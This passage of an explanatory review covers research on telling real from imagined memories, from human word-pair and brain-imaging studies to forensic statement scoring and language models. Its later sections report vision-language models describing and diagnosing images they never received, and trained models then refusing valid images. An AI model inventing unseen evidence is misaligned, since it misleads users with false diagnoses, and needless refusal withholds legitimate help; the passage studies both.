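### Recognising an item without knowing its source

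Garrison and colleagues' participants also recognised words they had produced themselves better than words they were given (90% against 83%, after subtracting false alarms). This is an example of the generation effect, in which people remember what they produce better than what they read or hear. Participants also recognised words they had spoken better than words they had only thought (89% against 83%).

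Effort therefore affects both whether a person recognises an item and whether they know where it came from. In 1994, Johnson, John Kounios and John Reeder made people respond at set times after a test item appeared, and found that they could tell old items from new ones before they could tell perceived items from imagined ones. So a hurried answer may rest on familiarity alone.

### The leaning towards "perceived"

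People often make more mistakes in one direction than in the other. Garrison and colleagues divided the mistakes on each kind of word into source confusions and failures to recognise the word. Source confusions made up a larger share of the mistakes on imagined words than of the mistakes on perceived words. This bias towards answering "perceived", called an externalising bias, did not depend on whether people read or listened, or whether they spoke or thought.

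The measure can exaggerate the bias, however, because people recognise words they imagined better than words they perceived (the generation effect). Suppose someone studies 100 words of each kind. They call four imagined words "perceived" and fail to recognise another four, so half of their mistakes on imagined words are about the source. They call four perceived words "imagined" and fail to recognise another twelve, so only a quarter of their mistakes on perceived words are about the source. The shares suggest a bias even though this person confuses the sources equally often in each direction. The generation effect in the experiment was smaller than in this example, so it may account for only part of the asymmetry.

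New words provide another check, since nobody perceived or imagined them during the study phase. In Johnson and colleagues' first experiment, students who imagined in their own voice wrongly remembered 15% of the new words as heard and only 2% as imagined, which fits the "it had to be you" effect. For students who imagined in the speaker's voice, the figures were 9% and 6%. In the second experiment, the women called 7% of new words "heard" and 10% "imagined", so the bias toward "heard" disappeared. Because the bias depends this much on the task, it is better explained by what people expect to remember than by a fixed habit.

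Ranjan and colleagues compare their language models with people who did a similar word-pair task in *Reality monitoring and metacognitive judgments in a false-memory paradigm*, a study by Saurabh Ranjan and Brian Odegaard. Participants often mistook words they had imagined for words they had perceived. They were about as confident when they made this mistake as when they correctly identified a word as imagined, so their confidence was little help in detecting the error.

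People may also lack insight into such mistakes while an experience is still going on. Lucid dreamers have this insight, since they know that an experience that feels real isn't. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, looked for it in people who were awake. Their earlier work had shown that people trying to detect a signal can mistake an imagined one for a real one. When the researchers added confidence ratings to the task, the ratings did not distinguish the imagined signals from the real ones.

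Ranjan and Odegaard (2024) report in a conference poster, *Reality Monitoring, Fast and Slow*, that people identified imagined items better when they got feedback on their accuracy than on their speed. Their confidence judgements about imagined items were better too. If this holds up, some mistakes come from how people weigh the evidence rather than from missing evidence. But speed feedback may have made people rush, and the comparison cannot show whether accuracy feedback helped or speed feedback did harm.

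### Remembering what one made with AI

*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people who had worked with a chatbot later remembered which parts were their own. The 184 participants, all in the US or the UK, thought of five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. They did half of the ideas and half of the sentences alone and the rest with a chatbot, covering every combination of the two. When they used the chatbot, they had to paste in its text and could delete parts of it but not type their own.

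About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. If they remembered working on a sentence, they had to say whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. The table gives the estimated share of correct answers.

| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
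| Own | Own | 92% | 92% |
| With AI | Own | 38% | 79% |
| Own | With AI | 64% | 80% |
| With AI | With AI | 79% | 89% |

There were two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. When participants had taken the idea from the chatbot but written the sentence themselves, they identified the idea's source correctly only 38% of the time and otherwise claimed the idea as their own. The odds of a correct answer fell from about 12 to 1 when they had done everything alone to about 0.6 to 1, which is the 95% drop that Zindulka and colleagues report.

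This mistake is the opposite of the externalising bias in the word-pair experiments, and it resembles unconscious plagiarism. One possible explanation is that, a week later, participants remembered the effort they had put into the sentence but not that the chatbot had supplied the idea before they started.

The design allows a simpler explanation. The test showed participants the sentence but not the idea, so if they recognised the sentence as their own, they could assume the idea was theirs too. This assumption is correct when both came from the same source and wrong otherwise, which is roughly the pattern in the table. When asked about their strategies, 58% of participants said that features of the writing such as tone, grammar or length could help them tell who wrote a text.

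But the assumption cannot fully explain the results. When participants had the idea and the chatbot wrote the sentence, they wrongly claimed the sentence as their own about 20% of the time. If they had simply assigned the idea to the same source as the sentence, they would have been right about the idea only about 20% of the time, but they were right 64% of the time. They must have remembered something about having had the idea, or else leaned towards claiming ideas when unsure.

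Zindulka and colleagues used a statistical model to try to separate remembering from guessing. It estimates that, when participants recognised an item, they remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time. Otherwise they guessed, favouring "on my own" for ideas and "with AI" for sentences. The model reproduced the average results well but not how answers varied together, so its estimates are best read as averages over many different items.

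Participants overestimated the accuracy of their memories by about 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. When the idea and the sentence came from the same source, people were somewhat more confident about the idea if they were right than if they were wrong. This link disappeared when the sources were mixed, and it was slightly reversed for chatbot ideas with self-written sentences. As with the imagined words, confidence was least useful in the conditions where people made the most mistakes.

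Participants also recognised an estimated 88% of the items they had made entirely with the chatbot, against 98% of those made entirely alone, which is consistent with the generation effect. But the experiment varied the use of AI and did not measure effort. Participants who used the chatbot also read a different style of text, worked in a different part of the screen and pasted instead of typing, and any of these could have changed what they remembered. Some may have worked harder to get a good answer from the chatbot than they would have to write the sentence themselves.

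## Brain imaging and patient studies

Questionnaires cannot show whether a memory's vividness leads people to judge an event real or whether that judgement makes the memory seem vivid. Brain measurements do not depend on how people describe their memories, and researchers can take them during the judgement or earlier, when people first see or imagine an item. Most of the studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve cell activity by a few seconds.

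### Visual areas and remembered pictures

Kensinger and Schacter (2006), in *Neural Processes Underlying Memory Attribution on a Reality monitoring Task*, gave 16 people the names of objects and had them picture each one. A photo of the object followed half of the names. Later, in the scanner, participants saw the names again and said whether they had seen the photo. When they said they had, regions that process visual information were more active, including the fusiform gyrus. When they said they hadn't, regions that researchers associate with thinking about oneself were more active. This is roughly what Johnson and Raye's theory predicts, since it holds that perceptual detail suggests a memory came from outside and traces of one's own thinking suggest it came from within.

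Visual activity can also precede the mistake. In *Visual Imagery and False Memory for Pictures*, Stephan-Otto, Siddi and colleagues (2017) scanned 26 people who studied 45 words and 45 pictures of common objects. They found activity in visual areas for words that people later misremembered as pictures, probably because people had pictured those objects vividly while reading.

There is also some evidence on contextual detail. According to *Defining imagination* (2026), regions that handle the setting of an event, such as the parahippocampal cortex, respond more to remembered events than to imagined future ones. The front of the hippocampus and the medial prefrontal cortex show the opposite pattern, which the review attributes to the extra work of constructing a new event. But people in such experiments usually know whether they are remembering or imagining, so the scans show a difference they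 could use to judge a source, but not whether they use it.

Even when brain activity varies with people's answers, as in Kensinger and Schacter's study, it isn't enough to determine which quality of the memory they relied on. The fusiform gyrus could be more active because the memory holds more visual detail, or because the person is searching harder for detail in a faint memory. Only an experiment that changes the detail itself, like the one with imagined voices, could distinguish between these explanations.

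### "Perceived or imagined?" and "me or you?"

Much of the imaging research concerns the medial anterior prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead where the two halves of the brain face each other. Researchers have linked this region to reality monitoring using two questions. In a word-pair task, the experimenter can ask whether the participant perceived or imagined the second word, or whether the participant or the experimenter said the pair aloud. A participant who reads out a complete pair has perceived the second word but also spoken it, so the word counts as external on the first question and self-generated on the second.

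In *Separable forms of reality monitoring supported by anterior prefrontal cortex*, Simons, Henson and colleagues (2008) scanned the same people while they recalled who had carried out a task and while they recalled whether an item had been perceived or imagined. Activity differed only in the medial anterior prefrontal cortex, which was more active during the "who" question and more closely correlated with the right lateral prefrontal cortex. Earlier research had linked the medial region to thinking about mental states, so the extra activity may come from thinking about oneself and another person rather than from a better or more thorough judgement of source.

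*The neural signature of reality‐monitoring*, a meta-analysis of imaging studies, found consistent activity in another region, lobule VI of the cerebellum, both when people told real from imagined items and when they told their own actions from someone else's. It suggests that producing something oneself leaves a lasting mark in the memory. That would be useful evidence for traces of cognitive operations, but lobule VI could be active for other reasons.

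Differences in brain structure also go with differences in ability. The paracingulate sulcus is a groove near the medial anterior prefrontal cortex that forms late in the womb and varies greatly in size. Some people appear to have none. Buda, Fornito and colleagues (2011), in *A Specific Brain Structural Basis for Individual Differences in Reality Monitoring*, selected 53 healthy volunteers according to whether scans showed the groove in each half of the brain, then tested them on 160 word pairs. The 13 people who lacked it on both sides did worse:

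| Question | No groove on either side | Groove on at least one side |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived or imagined? | 71% correct | 78% correct |
| Self or experimenter? | 82% correct | 87% correct |

The difference was barely significant overall and for the "who" question. It was slightly larger for the "perceived or imagined" question, but the scores varied more and it was not significant. There was no sign that the groove mattered more for one question than for the other. People without the groove were about as confident as everyone else, but their confidence was a poorer guide to whether their answers were right. Buda and colleagues suggest that they may have been unaware of their lower accuracy.

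In this task, the correct answer was "imagined" even when the participant had heard the experimenter supply the missing word. The question was therefore partly about whether the word had appeared on the screen, which may be why people found it harder.

### A threshold for signal strength

These studies concern memory, but people can also misjudge whether something is real or imagined while they are experiencing it. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* uses a separate term, reality testing, for the ability to make this judgement during the experience. In the best-known experiment on it, in 1910, Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there. None of them noticed the pictures.

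In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) ran a modern version online. Participants looked at flickering visual noise, imagined a striped pattern tilted to the left or right, and rated how vivid it was from 1 to 5. On the tenth and last trial, a faint real pattern gradually appeared, tilted either the same way as the imagined one or at right angles to it. Participants then said whether a pattern had been on the screen or only in their imagination. Each person did this last trial only once, because people who know that a real pattern might appear start to look for it.

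The researchers compared three models of the judgement. Let X be the signal from the screen, V the signal from imagining, and α the weight on what comes from the screen. The total strength P of the experience is then

separate signals: P = X

imagining suppresses seeing: P = αX − V

signals mix: P = αX + V.

The models keep separate totals for left and right tilt, and the person judges a pattern real when its total passes the researchers' threshold of 2.5. Suppose the screen supplies 1, imagining supplies 2 and α is 1. If both patterns tilt the same way, the total is 1 under separate signals, −1 under suppression and 3 under mixing, so only the mixing model predicts that the person will call the pattern real. If they tilt different ways, mixing gives totals of 1 and 2, both below the threshold.

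The results favoured mixing. Of the people shown a pattern that matched what they imagined, 41% judged it real, compared with 25% of those shown a pattern with the other tilt. Those who judged the matching pattern real also rated their imagery as more vivid, as if the real pattern had become part of the imagined one. This fits an earlier experiment in *Imagery adds stimulus-specific sensory evidence to perceptual detection* (Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming, 2022), in which people could detect a pattern in noise at a lower contrast when they were imagining the same pattern than when they were imagining a different one or nothing.

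The analysis may have produced part of the gap between 41% and 25%. The researchers recruited 400 people and kept 272. The people they excluded included 36 who reported a pattern with the wrong tilt. Someone who mistook their own imagined pattern for a real one would have reported the wrong tilt if the screen showed the other pattern, and would have been excluded. In the matching group, the same mistake counted as a correct report.

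In a second experiment with 339 people, no pattern appeared on the last trial. Forty people (12%) still said one had been there, and they rated their imagery more vivid than the others did. This rules out the possibility that people had rated the real pattern by mistake. The table shows the average vividness for both experiments, with the earlier trials for comparison.

| | Earlier trials | Last trial |
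|---|---|---|
| Matching pattern shown, judged real | 2.11 | 3.12 |
| Matching pattern shown, judged imagined | 2.48 | 2.16 |
| Nothing shown, judged real | 2.78 | 2.80 |
| Nothing shown, judged imagined | 2.24 | 2.29 |

When nothing was on the screen, people with the most vivid imagery were more likely to say "real", as expected if everyone used the same threshold. When a matching pattern was shown, the people who said "real" had reported weaker imagery beforehand. Dijkstra and Fleming explain that vivid imagery makes it harder for a person to set a threshold that separates imagined patterns from real ones. People may also have noticed that the last image was much stronger than their usual ones. Their judgement would then be closer to the one Johnson and Raye describe, in which people compare an event with what they expect of an imagined one.

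To look for the shared signal in the brain, the researchers reanalysed fMRI scans of 35 people who had rated the visibility of briefly shown pictures and, separately, the vividness of imagined ones. Both ratings correlated with activity in the same three regions: the pre-supplementary motor area, the anterior insula and the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. A classifier trained to recognise strong experiences in one task could recognise them in the other, but with only 52 to 53% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The overall activity of early visual cortex did not correlate with either rating.

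In 2025 the same laboratory published a scanning study in *Neuron* in which people had to make the reality judgement itself. Newsio's *Brain Distinguishes Reality from Imagination Using Signal Threshold in Visual Processing Region* (2025) describes 26 volunteers who saw or imagined diagonal lines on a noisy screen, with real lines present half the time. Live Science's *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain* reports that activity in the fusiform gyrus predicted whether people judged that they had seen the lines or imagined them. When people took imagined lines for real ones, the anterior insula was also active, according to Popular Science's *How does your brain know something is real?* Nakamura and Lau's commentary in the same journal, *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* (2025), summarises the finding as a signal in the fusiform gyrus that higher brain regions monitor. The anterior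 insula appears in both studies, which suggests it may have a role in evaluating strength. But fMRI is too slow to show whether the fusiform activity preceded the judgement or resulted from it.

A threshold on strength is simpler than weighing several qualities. In the worked example with two cues, a judge who looks only at detail would call an item perceived when its score is above 1.5, halfway between the two averages. An imagined item with a detail score of 2 and an effort score of 1.5 would pass, and this judge would put the probability that it was perceived at 0.62. A judge who also counts effort would put it at 0.5. On the threshold account, knowing that they are trying to imagine something does not make people less likely to mistake it for real, and 12% of people in the second experiment mistook their own deliberate images for real ones. However, everyone in the experiments was trying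 to imagine, so the researchers could not test whether more effort would have led to fewer mistakes.

Strength alone is also a poor guide in some ordinary cases. *Imagery* mentions that people can vividly imagine impossible objects, and that they can often move an image around at will, which they cannot do with a real object. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, now argue that sensory richness and a sense of control each provide only graded evidence. Some images come to mind unbidden, and people exert some control over perception when they pay attention. Dijkstra and colleagues propose that the brain combines such factors flexibly, a view much closer to the source monitoring framework than to the threshold account of 2023. They offer this as a direction for research and report no new data.

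### Hallucinations in schizophrenia

Many people with schizophrenia hear voices when nobody is speaking. A prominent explanation is that they mistake their own inner speech for someone else's. Simons and colleagues therefore place hallucinations on the same spectrum of reality monitoring errors as everyday confusions between real and imagined events.

*Testing continuum models of psychosis* (Garrison, Moseley and colleagues, 2017) summarises the evidence from patients, including a 2013 meta-analysis which found that patients who hallucinate attribute items they produced themselves to an outside source more often than healthy people or patients who don't hallucinate. The comparison with other patients makes it less likely that the illness in general, or its treatment, explains the result. But patients with schizophrenia also do worse at telling two outside sources apart, and at telling what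 they said from what they thought, so their mistakes may reflect a wider difficulty with identifying the sources of memories.

Buda and colleagues cite a study in which 44% of patients with schizophrenia lacked the paracingulate sulcus, a groove in the cortex, in both halves of the brain, compared with 27% of healthy people. Later research found that patients with a shorter groove were more likely to hallucinate. In *Did I imagine that?*, a preprint, 20 healthy people judged sources more accurately than 19 patients with hallucinations, and their accuracy was associated with how activity in the cortex around the groove was coordinated at rest. These findings don't show that the missing groove causes hallucinations, since more than a quarter of healthy people also lack it.

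If hallucinations lie at the far end of a normal range, healthy people who are prone to them should make similar mistakes. Garrison, Moseley and colleagues screened 677 adults with a questionnaire and tested 25 with high scores and 22 with low ones on a word-pair task. The groups did equally well, and the prone group was no more biased towards answering "perceived" or "the experimenter". In another experiment, 124 people tried to recall whether they had said words aloud or silently, and proneness again made no difference. The first experiment was small enough that it could reliably detect only a large effect, and of two earlier studies of hallucination-prone students, one had found such a bias and the other had not. The results still make it less likely that poor reality monitoring alone produces the voices.

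On the threshold account, a hallucination can come from an unusually strong inner signal or an unusually low threshold. Some evidence fits the strong signal. In one study that Garrison, Moseley and colleagues cite, healthy people who were more prone to hallucinations had more activity around the auditory cortex while they took in the items of a reality monitoring task. Simons, Henson and colleagues found that healthy people with more psychosis-like traits had less activity in the medial anterior prefrontal cortex, which might point to a problem with evaluating the signal. Both findings are correlations, and both routes could operate in the same person.

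### Confabulation and reality filtering

Some patients with brain damage act on memories that have nothing to do with their present situation. Most often, they insist on attending to their work. They explain themselves with stories, called confabulations, made up largely of fragments of their real past. They also don't know what day it is or where they are. Johnson and others have proposed that poor source monitoring is a cause of confabulation. Armin Schnider's group in Geneva instead attributes it to a failure of what they call orbitofrontal reality filtering, the process of sensing whether a thought that comes to mind concerns the present. Their patients had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, or to structures connected with it.

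In the group's test, patients look at a series of pictures and say whether each has already appeared in the series. They then repeat the task with the same pictures in a different order. Patients who confuse reality make more errors on the repeat, claiming to have seen a picture in the current series when they saw it in an earlier one. This increase doesn't depend on how well they recognise pictures in general, and it closely predicts how disoriented they are. When patients recover their sense of the present, their test performance also recovers.

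*An Electrophysiological Dissociation between Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering and Context Source Monitoring* (Bouzerda-Wahlen, Nahum and colleagues, 2015) combined this test with a test of source memory in fifteen healthy participants. They had learned to associate each picture with one of two backgrounds, coloured circles or coloured squares, and had to answer "yes" only if they had already seen the same picture on the same background in the current series. A picture that appeared for the first time in the second series required reality filtering, because it was familiar but new to that series. A picture that came back on the other background required memory for its context.

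People rejected the first kind of picture in about 1.0 seconds and the second in about 1.2 seconds. They were right 86% and 82% of the time, a difference that was not significant. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a distinctive signal for reality filtering 200 to 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and the researchers traced it to the orbitofrontal cortex. The signal associated with context came only after 400 milliseconds.

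Timing of this sort can show that two judgements rely on at least partly different processes, which questionnaires cannot. The patients' selective failure also suggests this, and Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues argue that poor source monitoring is very unlikely to explain the same symptoms. Whether reality filtering lies outside source monitoring depends partly on definitions. Deciding that a picture belongs to an earlier series means judging when one saw it, and Johnson's framework includes time in contextual detail. One could therefore interpret the result as a fast and a slow judgement about context, with damage to the fast one causing the confusion. The experiment also did not ask anyone to tell a seen picture from an imagined one, so it does not show whether these patients would fail at reality monitoring in that narrower sense.

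## Whether the wording of an account shows its source

Psychologists have looked for Johnson and Raye's cues in what people say because a court usually has only a witness's words to go on. If memories of real events hold more perceptual and contextual detail, accounts of those events should too, and invented accounts should contain more signs of reasoning.

Using the wording of another person's account to judge its source stretches reality-monitoring theory, which concerns how people judge their own memories. A listener learns only what the speaker puts into words, and a liar chooses those words in order to be believed.

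### Scoring a statement

Raters check a statement against a list of criteria. Suppose a witness says, "It was about ten at night and I was by the bus stop. A man in a yellow coat was shouting, and I was frightened. He must have been drunk, because he kept missing the kerb." "Ten at night" is a detail of time and "by the bus stop" is a detail of place. The yellow coat is a visual detail and the shouting is an auditory one. The fright counts as affective detail, and the inference that the man was drunk counts as a cognitive operation. Some raters mark each criterion as present or absent, some rate it on a scale, and others count the details and adjust for the length of the statement.

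There is no standard list of criteria for judging an account's source from its wording. Schooler, Gerhard and Loftus used two criteria in 1986, sensory detail and cognitive processes, to compare real memories with suggested ones. Siegfried Sporer and a colleague later proposed eight, including clarity, realism and whether the rater can reconstruct the course of events. Aldert Vrij's group uses only visual, auditory, spatial and temporal detail.

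### How large the differences are

In *Reality Monitoring: A Meta-analytical Review for Forensic Practice*, Gancedo and colleagues (2021) combined 251 results from 40 studies that compared accounts of perceived and invented events. They report d, the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. In the worked example with two cues, each cue had a d of 1. They also report a corrected value, δ, which estimates what the gap would be if raters scored with perfect consistency. Positive numbers mean that accounts of perceived events scored higher. The last column gives the range in which they expect 80% of the true effects to lie.

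| Criterion | Number of results | d | δ | Expected range of δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 23 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.03 to 1.10 |
| Reconstructability | 5 | 0.44 | 0.49 | −0.05 to 1.02 |
| Realism | 9 | 0.42 | 0.46 | −0.46 to 1.39 |
| Clarity | 7 | 0.36 | 0.40 | −0.80 to 1.59 |
| Sensory detail | 18 | 0.36 | 0.40 | −0.46 to 1.25 |
| Place | 25 | 0.25 | 0.28 | −0.59 to 1.15 |
| Affective detail | 15 | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.79 to 0.84 |
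| Cognitive operations | 33 | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.93 to 0.70 |
| Total score | 16 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.19 to 0.93 |

The ranges for most of the eight criteria include zero, so a criterion that works on average can point the wrong way in a particular kind of study. Only the range for time is entirely above zero. Visual and auditory detail, when scored separately, both did better than sensory detail as a whole, with δ of 0.50 and 0.73.

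The total score separates true accounts from invented ones only modestly. If scores follow bell curves of equal width and half the accounts are true, a rater who sets the cutoff midway between the two averages will be right about 61% of the time. Gancedo and colleagues conclude that the method is not accurate enough for court. Their error rate of about 29% is the share of invented accounts that score above the average true one, and a cutoff at that average would also reject half of the true accounts. An earlier meta-analysis, by Oberlader and others in 2016, put the difference in total score at 1.26, more than twice as large as theirs.

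Adding criteria did not help. Vrij's four criteria gave a δ of 0.81 and Sporer's eight gave 0.48, though the higher figure is based on only two results.

Cognitive operations are the most studied criterion and nearly the weakest. In adults, invented accounts contained more signs of thought, as the theory predicts (δ = −0.30). In children, true accounts contained more (δ = 0.70 for ages 3 to 8 and 0.25 for ages 9 to 16), although these samples were small. The result also depended on the scoring method. Invented accounts had more signs of thought when researchers counted them, but true accounts had more when researchers used rating scales. One possible reason is that a remark such as "I thought he was drunk" can report a thought the witness had during the event, and its wording does not distinguish that thought from the effort of making up a story.

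### Why the criteria need caution

Nearly all the studies took place in laboratories. Gancedo and colleagues point out that participants there have less at stake than real witnesses and produce less material, especially when they have to invent an event. A person with a strong reason to lie may prepare a fuller story, so the differences found in laboratories could be larger than those between real witnesses' true and invented accounts.

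Coaching is a related worry because the criteria are public, and someone who knows them can add a time, a colour and a noise to any story. A liar can also take these details from a real event, for example by setting an invented argument in a kitchen they know well. The meta-analysis compared results by age, type of event and scoring method, but not by whether anyone had coached the liars, so it does not show how far coaching weakens the criteria.

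Short statements are hard to score. Some studies accepted stories of 62 words, in which one more detail can raise the count from two to three. An honest witness may also give few details because they have forgotten the event or don't want to talk about it.

Perceptual and contextual details separated true from invented accounts better when people had watched the event on video (d = 0.54) than when they had lived through it (d = 0.34). Gancedo and colleagues see this as a serious problem for courts, which need to know whether a witness lived through an event or only perceived something like it, such as a film of a robbery.

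### Machine-written reviews

A language model writes hotel reviews without having stayed at the hotel. *Linguistic Markers of AI-Generated Text Versus Human-Generated Text* (Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson, 2023) compared ChatGPT's hotel reviews with reviews by people, 1,200 in all. According to a summary in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans* (2025), ChatGPT's reviews had a more "analytical" style, more emotional language and a more positive tone. In the human studies, affective detail did not separate true from invented accounts.

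AI reviews also showed signs of thinner sensory detail. emlyon business school describes research in which an AI review of a whisky tasting described "a pleasant and smooth drink", while human reviewers wrote more vividly. These comparisons are dated because they used early versions of ChatGPT, which much more capable models have replaced.

Even at the time, people had difficulty telling real hotel reviews from machine-written ones in *MAiDE-up* (2024), a dataset of 10,000 of each in ten languages, although the two kinds differed in style, structure and meaning. Practice seems to help. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans* cites research in which people who often used ChatGPT for writing identified machine text almost perfectly.

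Recognising a machine's style does not show whether the model had anything to describe. A model can write in the same style whether it is summarising a guest's notes about a stay or inventing the stay. To find out whether wording shows the source, researchers have to compare the same model's answers with and without source material.

### Describing images that were not there

Asadi and colleagues made this comparison with images. They wrote 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories such as X-rays, licence plates and paintings, and sent them to models without attaching a picture or mentioning that it was missing. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all leading systems in late 2025.

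On average across categories, the models answered as if they had seen an image more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The models did this less often in their ordinary chat products, but adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" brought the behaviour back.

GPT-5 checked each answer for any mention of a missing image or any sign of uncertainty, and the researchers counted all other answers as mirages. Those could include confident, general answers that described no picture, so the mirage rate partly measures how rarely models mentioned the missing image or showed uncertainty.

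The answers contain plenty of the detail that raters look for in human statements. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 reported kidney tissue with its filtering units and tubules, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle with branching fibres. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. A real slide could not show both kidney and heart muscle, but each description on its own reads like a report of something seen.

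The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, including a chest X-ray and a photo of a mole, 200 times each without supplying the images. Answers naming a disease outnumbered those that found the image normal or gave no diagnosis. Heart attacks and melanoma were among the common diagnoses. A failed upload could therefore lead to an alarming diagnosis with no warning that the model had received no image.

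Asadi and colleagues report that visual descriptions written without images were not noticeably different from descriptions written with them. They support this with examples but describe no test in which raters scored both kinds without knowing which was which. Their evidence is therefore weaker than that from the human studies, although the examples make the claim easy to believe.

### Right answers without images

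The answers were often correct as well. The researchers gave four models the questions from six standard tests of image understanding, first with the images and then without. They divided the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them to get a "mirage score". The models averaged 70% to 80%, and scores on individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical tests towards the top.

For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions (44%) in a microscopy test without images and 61.5% with them, so its mirage score was about 71%. Part of this score is due to luck, because each question had five options and random guessing would get 20% right, for a mirage score of 33%. The prompts also required the model to choose an option, so these scores measure how much the questions reveal about the answers, not how often a model would mislead a user.

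GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three tests when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the prompt did not mention the missing image. On one test, covering 30 academic subjects, it scored lower in 23 subjects and higher in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model behaving as if an image exists uses patterns in the questions that it does not use when it is asked to guess, though they say this explanation is an inference. The words "take your best guess" might also have led the model to try less hard.

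They also removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each test. With images, GPT-5.1 got 67% of the remaining academic questions right, compared with 76% on the full test, so it was evidently using the images. On the microscopy test, its score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random choice. The wording of the remaining questions had led all three models to wrong answers, so this low score suggests that GPT-5.1 often followed the wording even when it had the image.

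### Why detail is a poor cue in a model

The sensory detail in a person's account usually comes from having sensed something, and inventing more takes effort. A language model produces detail as it produces everything else, by predicting likely text. Descriptions of kidney slides in its training data mention tubules, so its description of a slide it was never given will probably mention them too. An experienced radiologist could also dictate a convincing report without a scan, but would know that there was no scan.

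Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same test, it outscored all the large image-reading models and beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. The model may have learned patterns in this particular test more than anything about chests, but the result shows that a model can learn to write visual explanations without seeing any images.

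*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* offers a reason why models with access to images also learn to do without them. Training rewards a model for giving the expected answer. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image, and let H measure the average uncertainty about the answer. The best model that ignores images then does worse in training than the best model that uses them by

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

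which is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If half the answers are "yes", ignoring the image costs 0.69 per question on the usual training measure. If 90% are "yes" the cost is 0.33, and if 99% are it is 0.06. The more predictable the answers, the less a model gains by looking.

The second part of the argument is that ordinary training includes no examples of missing images, so the model never learns how to handle them. The paper supposes that the model then answers as if it had received the kind of image that usually accompanies the question. This would explain the alarming diagnoses, since people mostly ask about images that show something noteworthy. But the paper assumes this process and does not observe it directly.

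The wording of one answer therefore does little to show whether a model saw an image, but comparing several answers might help. A model describing a real slide should report much the same tissue each time, whereas Gemini 3 Pro gave many different diagnoses for the same missing image. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers with and without the image, because similar answers would suggest that the image made no difference. Probes of a model's hidden states can also detect mirage answers.

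### Training models to decline

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* also tests a remedy called TIDE. The researchers first train the part of the model that passes image information to the language model to better match questions with their correct images. They then show the model each question with the correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. The model learns to answer when the image is correct and to decline in the other cases.

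They applied this to ten openly available models, some more than once with different random starting points, which gave 15 trained versions. The test had 1,000 new questions, each with the same four types of image. Before training, the models answered as if a blank or wrong image supported the question 45% to 88% of the time. After training, they did so 3% to 18% of the time. The table gives the averages for four trained versions of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

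| What the model received | Response counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | Answered as if it supported the question | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image of a different kind | Answered as if it supported the question | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the same kind | Answered as if it supported the question | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image | Declined to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The remaining errors are mostly on images that resemble the right one, such as another patient's chest X-ray. People also confuse similar sources more often, as the students did when they imagined words in the speaker's voice. The comparison is loose because the model has to check an image against a question, not remember where something came from.

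Training also made the models too cautious. The four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 3.5% to 25% of the correct images. One version of InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate of all, at 2.9%, but it refused 44% of the correct images, and its accuracy fell from 53% to 36%.

The counterexamples were essential. In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the researchers trained the model only on correct images, and its mirage rate rose from 45% to 96%. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images left the rate at 77%. When they added only blank images as counterexamples, the model learned to decline those but still answered about 92% of questions paired with the wrong image, because it had learned to recognise blank pictures rather than to check whether it had evidence for an answer.

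The figures depend on an automatic judge, GPT-5.5, which read a description of the image the model had received. Two people also labelled 420 of the responses, with a third settling disagreements. By the human labels, only about 60% of the answers the judge had called mirages were mirages. The true rates are therefore probably lower, both before and after training. The improvement carried over to a separate set of questions, where the rate fell from 38% to 5%. But all these tests used blank or wrong images, whereas Asadi and colleagues gave the model no image.

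## Behavioural tests of source judgement in language models

Researchers can also study source judgement by asking a model directly where a piece of information came from, in a conversation where the experimenter knows the answer. Ranjan and colleagues did this with their word-pair task.

The experiment used six openly available models. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion weights, each in its ordinary form and in one trained to run at lower numerical precision. The other two were Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, and the larger Llama 4. For each word pair, the model either copied the second word or filled a blank with its own, and rated how closely the words were related, from 0 to 100. Then it judged whether the second word was "external" or "internal" and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

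### Judging straight away

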